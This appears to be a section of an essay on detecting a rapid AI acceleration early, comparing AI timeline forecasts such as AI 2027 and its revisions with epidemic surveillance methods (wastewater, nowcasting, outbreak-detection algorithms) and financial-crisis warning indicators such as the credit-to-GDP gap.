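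Good forecasters are still worth consulting. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and an average over a million questions is weak evidence of how well forecasters predict a rare change in trend. AI systems can now do some of the forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success carries over to less traditional ones. An agency could use AI forecasters to update routine forecasts often and cheaply.

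### A model that included acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has built a feedback loop into its forecasting model, which one might expect to prevent the straight-line error. The group has published its revisions in unusual detail.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Even at publication, the scenario's timeline was earlier than its authors' median estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. In December 2025 the group published its *AI Futures Model*, which put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower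 estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events in February 2026. It divided actual progress on each quantity by predicted progress and found an overall pace of roughly 65%, though the quantities varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. The speedup of AI research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point. At 65% of the predicted pace, the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff would delay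 it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, citing the growing usefulness of AI coding agents. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The table shows their median dates for when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

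| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's August forecast had a wide range, from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th. But three forecasting methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave similar dates, and the forecasters wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

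Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were badly surprised less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led them to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. This put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. All the authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

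Reality was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace in August but was five months ahead in November, partly because the two figures measure different things. The August grade averaged many quantities over the whole period since the scenario began, while the November figure describes one quantity at one moment. An average since the start responds slowly to acceleration. On the worked path, when the current pace has doubled, the average pace since the start is only 1.4 times the starting pace. An agency that grades progress against a plan should therefore also report progress over just the last few months.

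Outside forecasters also lacked evidence that METR examined inside Anthropic, and Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published report. Some of the acceleration may already have been under way in August, in which case the surprise in November partly reflects a reporting delay.

Including a feedback loop in the model didn't help much, because someone still had to estimate when the loop would start to have a noticeable effect, and the December revision now seems to have moved that estimate in the wrong direction. Lifland and colleagues list several possible explanations for the error but reach no firm conclusion. They note that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling mistakes. The agreement among the three August methods was also weaker support than it seemed, because the same people chose the inputs to all of them.

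The direction of the revisions is weaker evidence of underreaction than the table suggests. Forecasters who consistently react too little to new evidence will keep revising in the same direction, as this group did throughout 2026. But it had moved its dates later in 2025, so over the whole period it looks more like a group that followed the latest evidence in both directions.

### Extending a curve too far

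Forecasters can also err by assuming that fast growth will continue. If a quantity on a logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, a forecast that extends its original exponential growth will reach the ceiling after 3.3 more doubling times, when the true value is 53% of the ceiling. After another 3.3 doubling times, the forecast is ten times the ceiling and the true value is 92% of it. The population curve that pointed to November 2026 failed in a similar way.

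In the data from Banerjee and Majumdar's experiment, cases rose by a factor of about 3.6 between day 5 and day 10. Even someone who compounded that rate correctly to day 35 would still have predicted 2.6 million cases, almost five times the true number, because the spread was already slowing. The participants' guesses were much further off in proportion.

Forecasts about AI in 2025 were too high on some measures and too low on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow down, while revenue was nowhere near a comparable limit. An agency should therefore avoid basing an alarm on a measure close to its upper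 limit.

Some well-known predictions about AI were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent public forecasts, had settled five of its 11 entries by September 2026, and only one of the five had come true. The failures include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had considered very unlikely. Prominent forecasts are probably bolder than most, so the site's 20% success rate does not describe AI forecasts in general.

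Critics suspect the same error in the newest forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the time horizons in *AI 2027* with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario's horizons more than 100 times too long. Part of this gap arises because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. A constant gap would mislead anyone who reads a time horizon literally, but it would not slow the trend. More seriously, Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

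Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli says that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the speedup at Anthropic, and that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match experts in fields where data are harder to collect.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI progress is still accelerating. OpenAI's scores on an index that combines many AI benchmarks began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores show a similar break in late 2025, and both companies' scores rise in roughly a straight line before and after the break. If Anthropic simply adopted the same training method later, its rate of progress doubled once and need not increase again.

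Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) describes the possibility that the acceleration compounds, and notes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues tried adding an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 to their model, before the 1.7 in November 2026. A straight line through those two values gives 2.2 by May 2027. If the part above 1 keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, the speedup reaches about 3.5 by then. If the increase was a single step, the speedup stays at 1.7.

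## How epidemic surveillance detects growth early

Health agencies often have to judge from a few weeks of figures whether growth will continue, and they have much more practice at this than anyone who monitors AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tracked the same waves of infection in several kinds of data and checked afterwards which had changed first.

### One infection, from exposure to death

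Nobody observes a COVID-19 infection when it happens, and symptoms usually begin around five days later, though they can take two weeks (Peccia, Zulli and colleagues, 2020, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*). Infected people also shed the virus in their stool, so laboratories can measure it in sewage. Shedding starts between two days before symptoms and three days after, according to Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021, *Making waves*). Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021, *Making Waves*) use an earlier range of one to six days before symptoms. The evidence is thin, and Bibby and colleagues rely partly on experiments with 12 monkeys, only two of which shed virus in their stool before they had a fever.

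The table uses the range from Bibby and colleagues and assumes a prompt test. The days for hospital admission and death are rough figures for the 2020 strains.

| Event | Typical day | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0 | Nowhere | Nobody observes it |
| Virus enters sewage | 3–8 | Wastewater results, 1–3 days later | Shedding and water flow vary |
| Symptoms | 5 | Visits to doctors and emergency departments | Other illnesses look the same |
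| Positive test | 5–8 | Case counts, test positivity | Depends on who seeks a test |
| Hospital admission | About 12 | Hospital records | Only severe cases appear |
| Death | About 23 | Death registrations | Arrives very late |

The earliest of these signals is usually the noisiest. Peccia and colleagues measured the virus twice in each day's sample of sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. One measurement explained only 62–75% of the variation in the other, depending on which part of the virus's genome they targeted. Shedding also differs between variants. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people with the Omicron variant shed 50–60% less virus, so the same reading would mean at least twice as many infections. A death leaves less doubt about how serious the infection was. The time from infection to death also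 varies a lot between people, so the deaths from one day's infections are spread over weeks, which smooths out random jumps.

Deaths are a cleaner signal, but waiting for them gives the epidemic time to grow. If one infected person in 100 dies, a town's first death suggests about 100 infections 23 days earlier. If infections double every three days, the daily number has grown about 200-fold since then.

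### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the number of people a typical infected person goes on to infect. Cases rise if R is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. How fast they rise also depends on the generation interval, the time between one infection and the next. With an R of 2, cases double every three days if the interval is three days, and every 20 years if it is 20 years. The interval plays the same role as the time around the feedback loop in Ord's objection to the growth equation.

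Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show how to get from a growth rate to R. Suppose cases grow at a continuous rate r per day and every generation interval lasts exactly G days. Over G days the number of new cases multiplies by e^(rG), and in the same time each case produces R new ones, so

R = e^(rG).

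In reality, some people pass the infection on sooner than others. The quick infections start compounding early, which more than makes up for the slow ones, so a disease with varied intervals needs a lower R to grow at the same speed. The formula above therefore gives the highest R consistent with a given r and G. A common simple model, in which people recover at a constant rate, gives R = 1 + rG instead. The general relationship is

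1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da,

where g(a) describes how a person's onward infections are distributed over the number of days, a, since that person's own infection.

For the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities, the growth rate r was about 0.20 per day. Using a mean generation interval of 2.85 days from a study of Japanese households, Wallinga and Lipsitch get an upper limit of 1.77 for the reproduction number R. The simple model gives 1.57, and the observed spread of intervals gives 1.73. The choice of formula matters much more for hepatitis C, which had a growth rate of 0.096 per year and an interval of about 20 years. The upper limit for R is then 6.8, while the simple model gives 2.9.

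The same calculation works on the American case counts that Banerjee and Majumdar showed their participants. Cumulative cases rose from 338 to 1,312 in five days and to 4,661 in the next five, so new cases rose from 974 to 3,349, a ratio of 3.44. The growth rate r is therefore ln(3.44)/5, or 0.247 per day, and the doubling time is ln(2)/0.247, or 2.8 days. The mathematics magazine Plus reports a mean generation time for COVID-19 of three to five days in the settings researchers had studied. With those generation times, the upper limit for R is between 2.1 and 3.4, while the simple model gives 1.7 to 2.2. Laboratories were expanding testing at the time, so the true R may have been lower.

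Estimating the growth rate requires no assumption about generation intervals, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* points out. It is therefore safer to use for a new process whose feedback loop nobody has timed. The reproduction number, R, is more useful for planning a response because it shows how much transmission people have to prevent before cases start to fall.

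A reproduction number (R) that stays constant above 1 produces ordinary exponential growth. Epidemiologists can raise an alarm at that point because exponential growth in infections is already dangerous. Exponential growth has been normal in AI for years, so a monitor has to detect a rise in the growth rate (r), which takes more data.

### Late reports and nowcasting

The latest figures in almost any surveillance system are too low because some reports have not yet arrived. *Nowcast-It* gives reporting delays ranging from several days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. Nowcasting corrects recent figures by predicting how much later reports will add to each one.

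In the made-up example below, cases grow by 10% a day. In past records, 40% of cases were reported on the same day, 70% by the next day, 90% by the day after that and the rest a day later.

| Day | True cases | Share reported so far | Reported cases | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Two days ago | 110 | 90% | 99 | 110 |
| Yesterday | 121 | 70% | 85 | 121 |
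| Today | 133 | 40% | 53 | 133 |

Reported cases have almost halved in three days, although the epidemic has grown by a third. Dividing each day's reported cases by the share normally reported by then recovers the true numbers. Real nowcasts also give a range, which is widest for the most recent day. If only 35% of today's cases had been reported instead of 40%, the same 53 reports would mean 151 cases instead of about 133.

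A nowcast's accuracy depends on its record of past reporting delays, and those delays change when laboratories fall behind. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking* that nowcasts for New York City in spring 2020 had smaller errors when they used the last two weeks of data instead of the last three, perhaps because the shorter window adapted faster. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* that health agencies still underuse nowcasting methods because the methods are complex and poorly documented.

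According to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Germany temporarily used thresholds on the seven-day hospitalization incidence to determine how strict pandemic restrictions should be. This figure was especially delayed because officials dated each hospital patient by the day a health authority had registered the infection. Someone who tested positive on Monday and entered hospital ten days later was therefore added to Monday's figure ten days late. A fixed threshold on the uncorrected number would tend to trigger restrictions too late during a rise.

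Reporting delays also cause larger errors as growth speeds up. In the worked example for AI software, a month-old figure understates the current level by 23% when the pace has doubled and by 66% when it has increased tenfold.

### Separating outbreaks from ordinary variation

Even with complete counts, epidemiologists need a way to identify which ones are unusual. England and Wales have had an automated system for this since the early 1990s, which uses an algorithm by the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues. Each week, for each disease, the algorithm takes counts from the same time of year in earlier years, fits a regression with a long-term trend, and calculates the expected count and an upper limit. A count above the limit triggers an alarm. The algorithm gives less weight to past outbreaks because they would otherwise raise the limit and hide the next outbreak.

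In a simplified version, suppose the regression expects 20 cases and the variance of the counts is twice what pure chance would produce. The standard deviation is then √40, or 6.3, and a limit 2.58 standard deviations above the expected count is about 36. Random variation would push the count above this limit about 0.5% of the time, so a system that checks 2,000 diseases every week would produce about ten false alarms a week.

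The method is much better at catching jumps than slow growth. If cases start at 20 and grow by 20% a week, they pass 36 in the fourth week. At 5% a week, they take 13 weeks. Growth that continues for years may never trigger an alarm, because the regression comes to treat it as the normal trend. (Some researchers look for rising variance and autocorrelation instead of high counts.)

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) compared versions of the algorithm using twenty years of weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases. It separated each series into ordinary cases and outbreaks, shifted one part by 12 months and recombined the two, which produced realistic data with outbreaks at known dates. Designers of AI indicators could similarly add simulated accelerations to real data.

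Results from small hospital datasets were less reassuring. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, the Farrington algorithm detected all seven sporadic outbreaks. For infections that were always present, the six algorithms tested gave too many false alarms in nine of 42 cases, six of them with Farrington. Health agencies can tolerate some false alarms because they normally investigate an alarm before acting on it. In *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) treat a statistical alarm as an outbreak only after investigators find that it matters for public health.

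### How much time wastewater gained

Peccia and colleagues collected sludge almost every day from 19 March to 1 June 2020 at a treatment plant serving about 200,000 people. Changes in the virus concentration came six to eight days ahead of changes in positive tests counted by the date officials reported them. They came only zero to two days ahead when tests were counted by the date people took them, and the analysis allowed for a one-day lag. So most of the week's lead came from slow test reporting. The virus concentration was also one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. The researchers froze their samples for later analysis, so achieving these leads in practice would require a laboratory to produce each result on the day of sampling.

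Even one week of extra warning is valuable when growth is fast. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised a week earlier comes when there are only a fifth as many infections.

Bibby and colleagues calculated that, where tests are easy to get, wastewater results can arrive anywhere from four days before clinical test results to six days after them. In the best case, shedding begins two days before symptoms, the wastewater result takes one day, and the result of a test taken when symptoms start takes three. In the worst case, shedding begins three days after symptoms start, the wastewater result takes three more days, and the test result is immediate. Sewage can take up to 35 hours to reach a treatment plant, and many plants pool their samples over 24 hours before a laboratory starts work. Wastewater's lead can be longer where tests are scarce or many infections cause no symptoms.

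Olesen and colleagues compared eight studies that estimated how far wastewater signals run ahead of case counts. The estimates ranged from 0 to 14 days, and the 14-day figure came from looking at the curves by eye. They conclude that the lead depends on the place, the supply of tests and the statistical method, and that several different leads often fit the data about equally well. In their view, wastewater is probably more valuable as an independent check on whether infections are rising or falling than as an early warning. Olesen and both colleagues worked for Biobot Analytics, a wastewater testing company, so they had little commercial reason to play down the lead.

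Some later papers are less careful. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* found the strongest association with infections on the same day, but described an early warning window of 0 to 17 days because the association remained statistically significant for that long. Waves of infection last for weeks, so today's infections would also correlate with infections many days later, and a correlation at 17 days does not show that wastewater gives 17 days of warning.

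Liabeuf and colleagues provide the longest record, with 345 samples from Montpellier, France, between July 2020 and November 2025. During the pandemic, the wastewater signal preceded hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days and deaths by up to 30. The 30-day figure is somewhat doubtful because it was also the longest lead they tested. They sampled once or twice a week and had to estimate the daily values in between, and about a quarter of the best-fitting leads were not statistically significant. The lead also varied greatly between waves. The researchers acknowledge that they identified the lead retrospectively and did not test real-time forecasts.

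An indicator that rises before hospitalizations does not necessarily improve forecasts of them. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) found that viral loads preceded hospitalizations by up to eight days, but adding them to models that forecast hospitalizations a week ahead brought no statistically significant improvement. The best model used only past hospitalizations and had an average error of 4.76%. Recent hospital figures apparently already contained most of the useful information. However, these results are averages over 2022 and 2023, and they can hide how accurate the models were at the start of a wave, when an early warning system most needs accuracy.

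Norway's pilot programme offers some evidence from reports written at the time. According to *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway*, the wastewater reports noted a slight increase in weeks 37 and 38 of 2022, before a new wave, while the national COVID-19 reports described a flat or slightly decreasing trend. But the wastewater figures fluctuated from week to week, and nobody could tell then whether a higher value was a real increase or measurement error.

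### Symptoms and test positivity

Syndromic surveillance counts people with symptoms such as cough or fever before a laboratory identifies the cause. In Montpellier, these counts generally changed before positive tests, which changed before hospital admissions and deaths. In the first Omicron wave, the counts rose before virus levels in wastewater did. Over the whole pandemic, emergency visits correlated more closely with wastewater levels than test results did. Liabeuf and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the French emergency network covers 96% of emergency visits, whereas testing policy kept changing. An early signal can therefore have fairly little noise if it covers nearly everyone. Syndromic counts cannot separate COVID-19 from influenza and other infections with the same symptoms, but this mattered less while COVID-19 caused most of those symptoms.

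Test positivity, the share of tests that are positive, helps distinguish a spreading disease from expanded testing. If a laboratory doubles its tests from 1,000 to 2,000 and finds 200 cases instead of 100, the case count doubles but positivity stays at 10%. In New Haven, positivity gave no earlier warning than case counts, since the wastewater signal led both by zero to two days when results were dated by when people took the tests. Positivity can also mislead when the mix of people tested changes, and may fall simply because people without symptoms start getting tested.

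### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends tried to avoid reporting delays by using Google searches to estimate the proportion of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published this figure only after collecting reports. In February 2013, Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

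Lazer and colleagues attribute Google Flu Trends' errors partly to how Google chose its search terms. From 50 million terms, Google picked those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some probably matched by chance or because people used them in winter. They also blame Google's frequent changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which changed what people searched for even when their health had not. They call the underlying mistake "big data hubris", the assumption that a large new dataset can replace traditional data. They found that combining the search data with the CDC's older figures and recalibrating regularly would have worked substantially better than using either source alone.

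The same problem could affect measures of AI based on how people use a product. The developer can change the product at any time, and the numbers may then jump without any change in what AI can do.

### Forecasts when the trend turned

From July 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a consortium working with the CDC, collected forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them, made one to four weeks ahead. Forecasters gave ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time, but in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. The Hub's combined forecast was generally among the most reliable, but in November 2020 even its ranges for the following week contained the actual number less than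 half the time.

The CDC stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set it published, actual case counts fell outside the 95% range in most places at every forecast horizon.

Lopez and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed next week's cases would equal last week's. Only seven teams' models beat it for state forecasts and only 11 for national forecasts. The baseline's central estimate was bound to be wrong when cases were rising or falling, but the baseline outperformed most teams because its prediction ranges were wider. Teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during declines. They were most likely to forecast an increase around the peak, just as growth was ending. Only three of the 26 models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

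One model's 95% ranges contained the actual figure close to 95% of the time in every phase. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it is hard to know how accurate its ranges would have been then.

In the United States, forecasts of deaths were better than forecasts of cases, probably because modellers could use reported cases as a leading indicator of deaths. No traditional data gave similar notice of cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also found that forecast ranges were overconfident. Models in that study beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only over shorter periods for cases.

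### Lessons for other transitions

An agency should watch growth rates as well as levels, but it has to correct for late reports first. In the nowcasting example, the uncorrected figures gave the growth rate the wrong sign. The agency should also be wary of precise forecasts during rapid change. Judging by the Hub's experience, a statement that growth has sped up is more likely to be right than a narrow range for next month.

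Random sampling avoids the biases of data that depend on who comes forward. Britain's Office for National Statistics tested a random sample of households during the pandemic. But random samples are poor at finding rare things. If 1% of people are infected, a sample of 10,000 finds about 100, give or take 20. If only one person in 10,000 is infected, it finds one on average and has a 37% chance of finding none. By contrast, *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* suggests that wastewater can reveal the virus at case rates of about one per 100,000. Random samples are therefore better for calibrating an early signal than for replacing it. For AI, this could mean measuring the speedup on randomly chosen research tasks, since companies may prefer to publish their best examples.

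Measuring upstream gives earlier warning but noisier data. For AI, upstream probably means the work inside companies that build new systems, well before products or economic statistics change. Comparing several independent data streams helps with the noise. Olesen and colleagues explain that if reported cases rise while pathogen levels in wastewater stay flat, more testing may be the reason, whereas if wastewater levels rise and cases stay flat, tests may be missing infections. The streams have to fail for different reasons, however, so three figures from the same company's internal logs would add little protection against an error in the logs.

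The comparison with epidemics has limits. Epidemics recur, so Montpellier's researchers could compare seven waves and Farrington's algorithm can use data from earlier years, but nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. Epidemiologists also know that each infection comes from another infection, while there is still dispute over whether AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough to accelerate. Public authorities can usually sample sewage, but AI companies control most of the upstream data about their research.

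Researchers repeatedly measured the delay between infection and hospital admission, and revised their estimates as variants changed. Nobody has a comparable record of the delay between a new capability inside an AI company and its appearance in published figures. An agency could start building one now by logging when each model finishes training, when the company first uses it for research, and when outsiders first learn of the results.

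## How well indicators of bubbles and financial crises work

Financial crises resemble an AI transition more closely than epidemics do in three ways. Economists have far fewer crises to learn from than epidemiologists have epidemic waves, which come almost every year. Economists also disagree about what causes crises. Finally, investors and governments may change their behaviour when they read a warning, whereas a virus does not. Economists have spent several decades finding out which indicators of crises work.

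### The signals approach

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching a set of monthly indicators, such as exports and share prices, each with its own threshold. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. They counted a month as a crisis when a combined measure of the currency's fall and the central bank's loss of foreign reserves was more than three standard deviations above its mean.

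Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, a signal occurs whenever credit growth is in the top fifth of that country's past values. The percentile is the same for every country, but the growth rate that triggers a signal is higher in countries where credit has usually grown quickly.

Kaminsky and colleagues choose the percentile using a noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio is better. The table shows a made-up indicator over 1,000 months, 200 of which fall within the 24 months before a crisis.

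| Signal when the indicator is in its | Correct signals | False signals | Pre-crisis months with a signal | Quiet months with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio | Chance of a crisis after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 104 | 196 | 52% | 24.5% | 0.47 | 35% |
| Top 20% | 80 | 120 | 40% | 15% | 0.38 | 40% |
| Top 10% | 48 | 52 | 24% | 6.5% | 0.27 | 48% |
| Top 5% | 28 | 22 | 14% | 2.8% | 0.20 | 56% |

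The top 5% has the lowest ratio, so the rule selects it, even though the indicator then gives no signal in 86% of pre-crisis months. A low ratio means that signals are reliable, but the ratio includes no separate penalty for missed crises. A policymaker who gave the two error rates equal weight in the loss function described earlier would choose the top 30% instead.

In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) applied the approach to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. In the selected results below, a crisis counts as "called" if the indicator gave at least one signal in the period they examined around it.

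| Indicator | Currency crises: noise-to-signal ratio | Called | Chance after a signal | Banking crises: noise-to-signal ratio | Called | Chance after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted exchange rate, relative to trend | 0.22 | 58% | 62% | 0.35 | 52% | 24% |
| Share prices | 0.46 | 66% | 48% | 0.46 | 76% | 23% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 80% | 42% | 0.68 | 79% | 14% |
| Inflation-adjusted interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 32% | 0.68 | 96% | 17% |
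| Imports | 0.87 | 59% | 30% | 1.75 | 64% | 6% |

The interest rate signaled 96% of banking crises, but it also gave signals so often at other times that a signal raised the chance of a banking crisis only from about 12% to 17%.

The chances after a signal are much lower for banking crises mainly because banking crises were rarer. If P is the base rate and N is the noise-to-signal ratio, the chance of a crisis after a signal is

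P / (P + N(1 − P)).

For the exchange rate as an indicator of currency crises, P is about 27% and N is 0.22, so the probability that a crisis follows a signal is roughly 62%. At the 5% base rate assumed earlier for an AI transition, the probability for an equally good indicator would be only 19%.

These figures come from the same crises that the researchers used to set the thresholds. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well the approach would have worked before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, because an analyst working in April 1997 could not yet know whether later signals were right. They combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with low noise-to-signal ratios.

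The test covered 460 monthly observations from 23 countries, of which 122 came within 24 months before a crisis. With an alarm at a probability of 25%, the approach gave 83 alarms. Of these, 52 were false, and the other 31 covered only a quarter of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed within 24 months of 37% of the alarms, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm. Raising the cutoff to 50% left six alarms, five of them correct. The approach still did better than guessing, while the two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts. It was somewhat better at ranking countries by vulnerability than at predicting when crises would occur. Its probabilities explained 28% of the variation in how severely countries suffered in 1997.

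None of the three models included the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves, which many economists stressed after the crisis. Reinhart and colleagues list this ratio for mid-1997. It was 300% in Korea, 160% in Indonesia and 107% in Thailand, so it would have been an excellent indicator for those three countries. But Malaysia and the Philippines also had crises, with ratios of only 55% and 66%. An indicator added after a crisis will nearly always fit that crisis well, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will predict the next one.

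Reinhart and colleagues also report results by Liliana Rojas-Suarez on individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard official measure of a bank's health, flagged only 7% of the cases and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86. The spread between a bank's lending and deposit rates flagged 73%, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28. Presumably a weak bank could keep its reported capital looking sound for a while, but could not easily hide the rates it needed to charge and pay. For the same reason, a figure that an organisation reports about its own safety may be a poor indicator.

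### The credit-to-GDP gap

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) favours a much simpler indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its trend. Economists take total credit to households and non-financial companies as a share of GDP, estimate a smooth trend, and subtract it. The level alone is not very informative, since the share has drifted upwards for decades in the United States, probably because the financial system has developed.

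The usual tool is the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If c is the credit-to-GDP ratio in each quarter and μ is the trend, the filter chooses the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(c_t − μ_t)² + λΣ[(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]².

The first part penalises a trend that differs from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. A larger λ makes the trend smoother. Economists typically set λ at 1,600 for quarterly output. For credit, they prefer 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles.

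Under Basel III, the international banking rules adopted after the 2008 crisis, regulators use the gap as a guide when setting the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital of up to 2.5 percentage points that banks build up during a credit boom to absorb later losses.

An official has to estimate the trend at the end of the data, where it is least certain. Suppose credit is 104%, 112% and 120% of GDP in three successive years, and the official uses the average of nearby years as the trend. In the third year the trend is 112%, so the gap between credit and its trend is 8 points. If credit then rises to 128% and 136%, the five-year average centred on the third year is 120% and the gap disappears. If credit instead falls to 112% and 104%, the average is 110.4% and the gap grows to 9.6 points. The estimate of the third-year gap therefore depends on what happens later, and the more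 elaborate Hodrick-Prescott filter has the same weakness.

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) examines how much estimates of the gap between the US credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend change as more data arrive. It compares the gap as it would have appeared in each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with an estimate that uses all the data. With most of the several methods used to estimate the trend, the typical revision was 75% to 150% as large as the typical gap, and the early and final figures had opposite signs 25–40% of the time. Corrections to the underlying statistics caused very little of the revision. When the early figure was in the top tenth of its range, the final figure was also in its top tenth at most 40% of the time.

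Several versions of the gap would have triggered a requirement for extra capital between 2001 and 2003, although the final figures would not have. Edge and Meisenzahl put the largest resulting capital shortfalls at $58.8 billion in late 2001 and $67.3 billion in mid-2003. They cite an estimate that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.86. At that rate, the shortfalls would have reduced lending by about $109 billion and $125 billion while the economy was recovering from a recession.

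Edge and Meisenzahl, however, count an alarm as false if a later estimate of the gap disagrees with it, whether or not a crisis follows. The American financial crisis began in 2007, about four years after the mid-2003 alarm and within the five-year limit that Drehmann and Juselius set for a useful warning. A regulator who responded to the alarm by asking banks for more capital might therefore have been right to do so.

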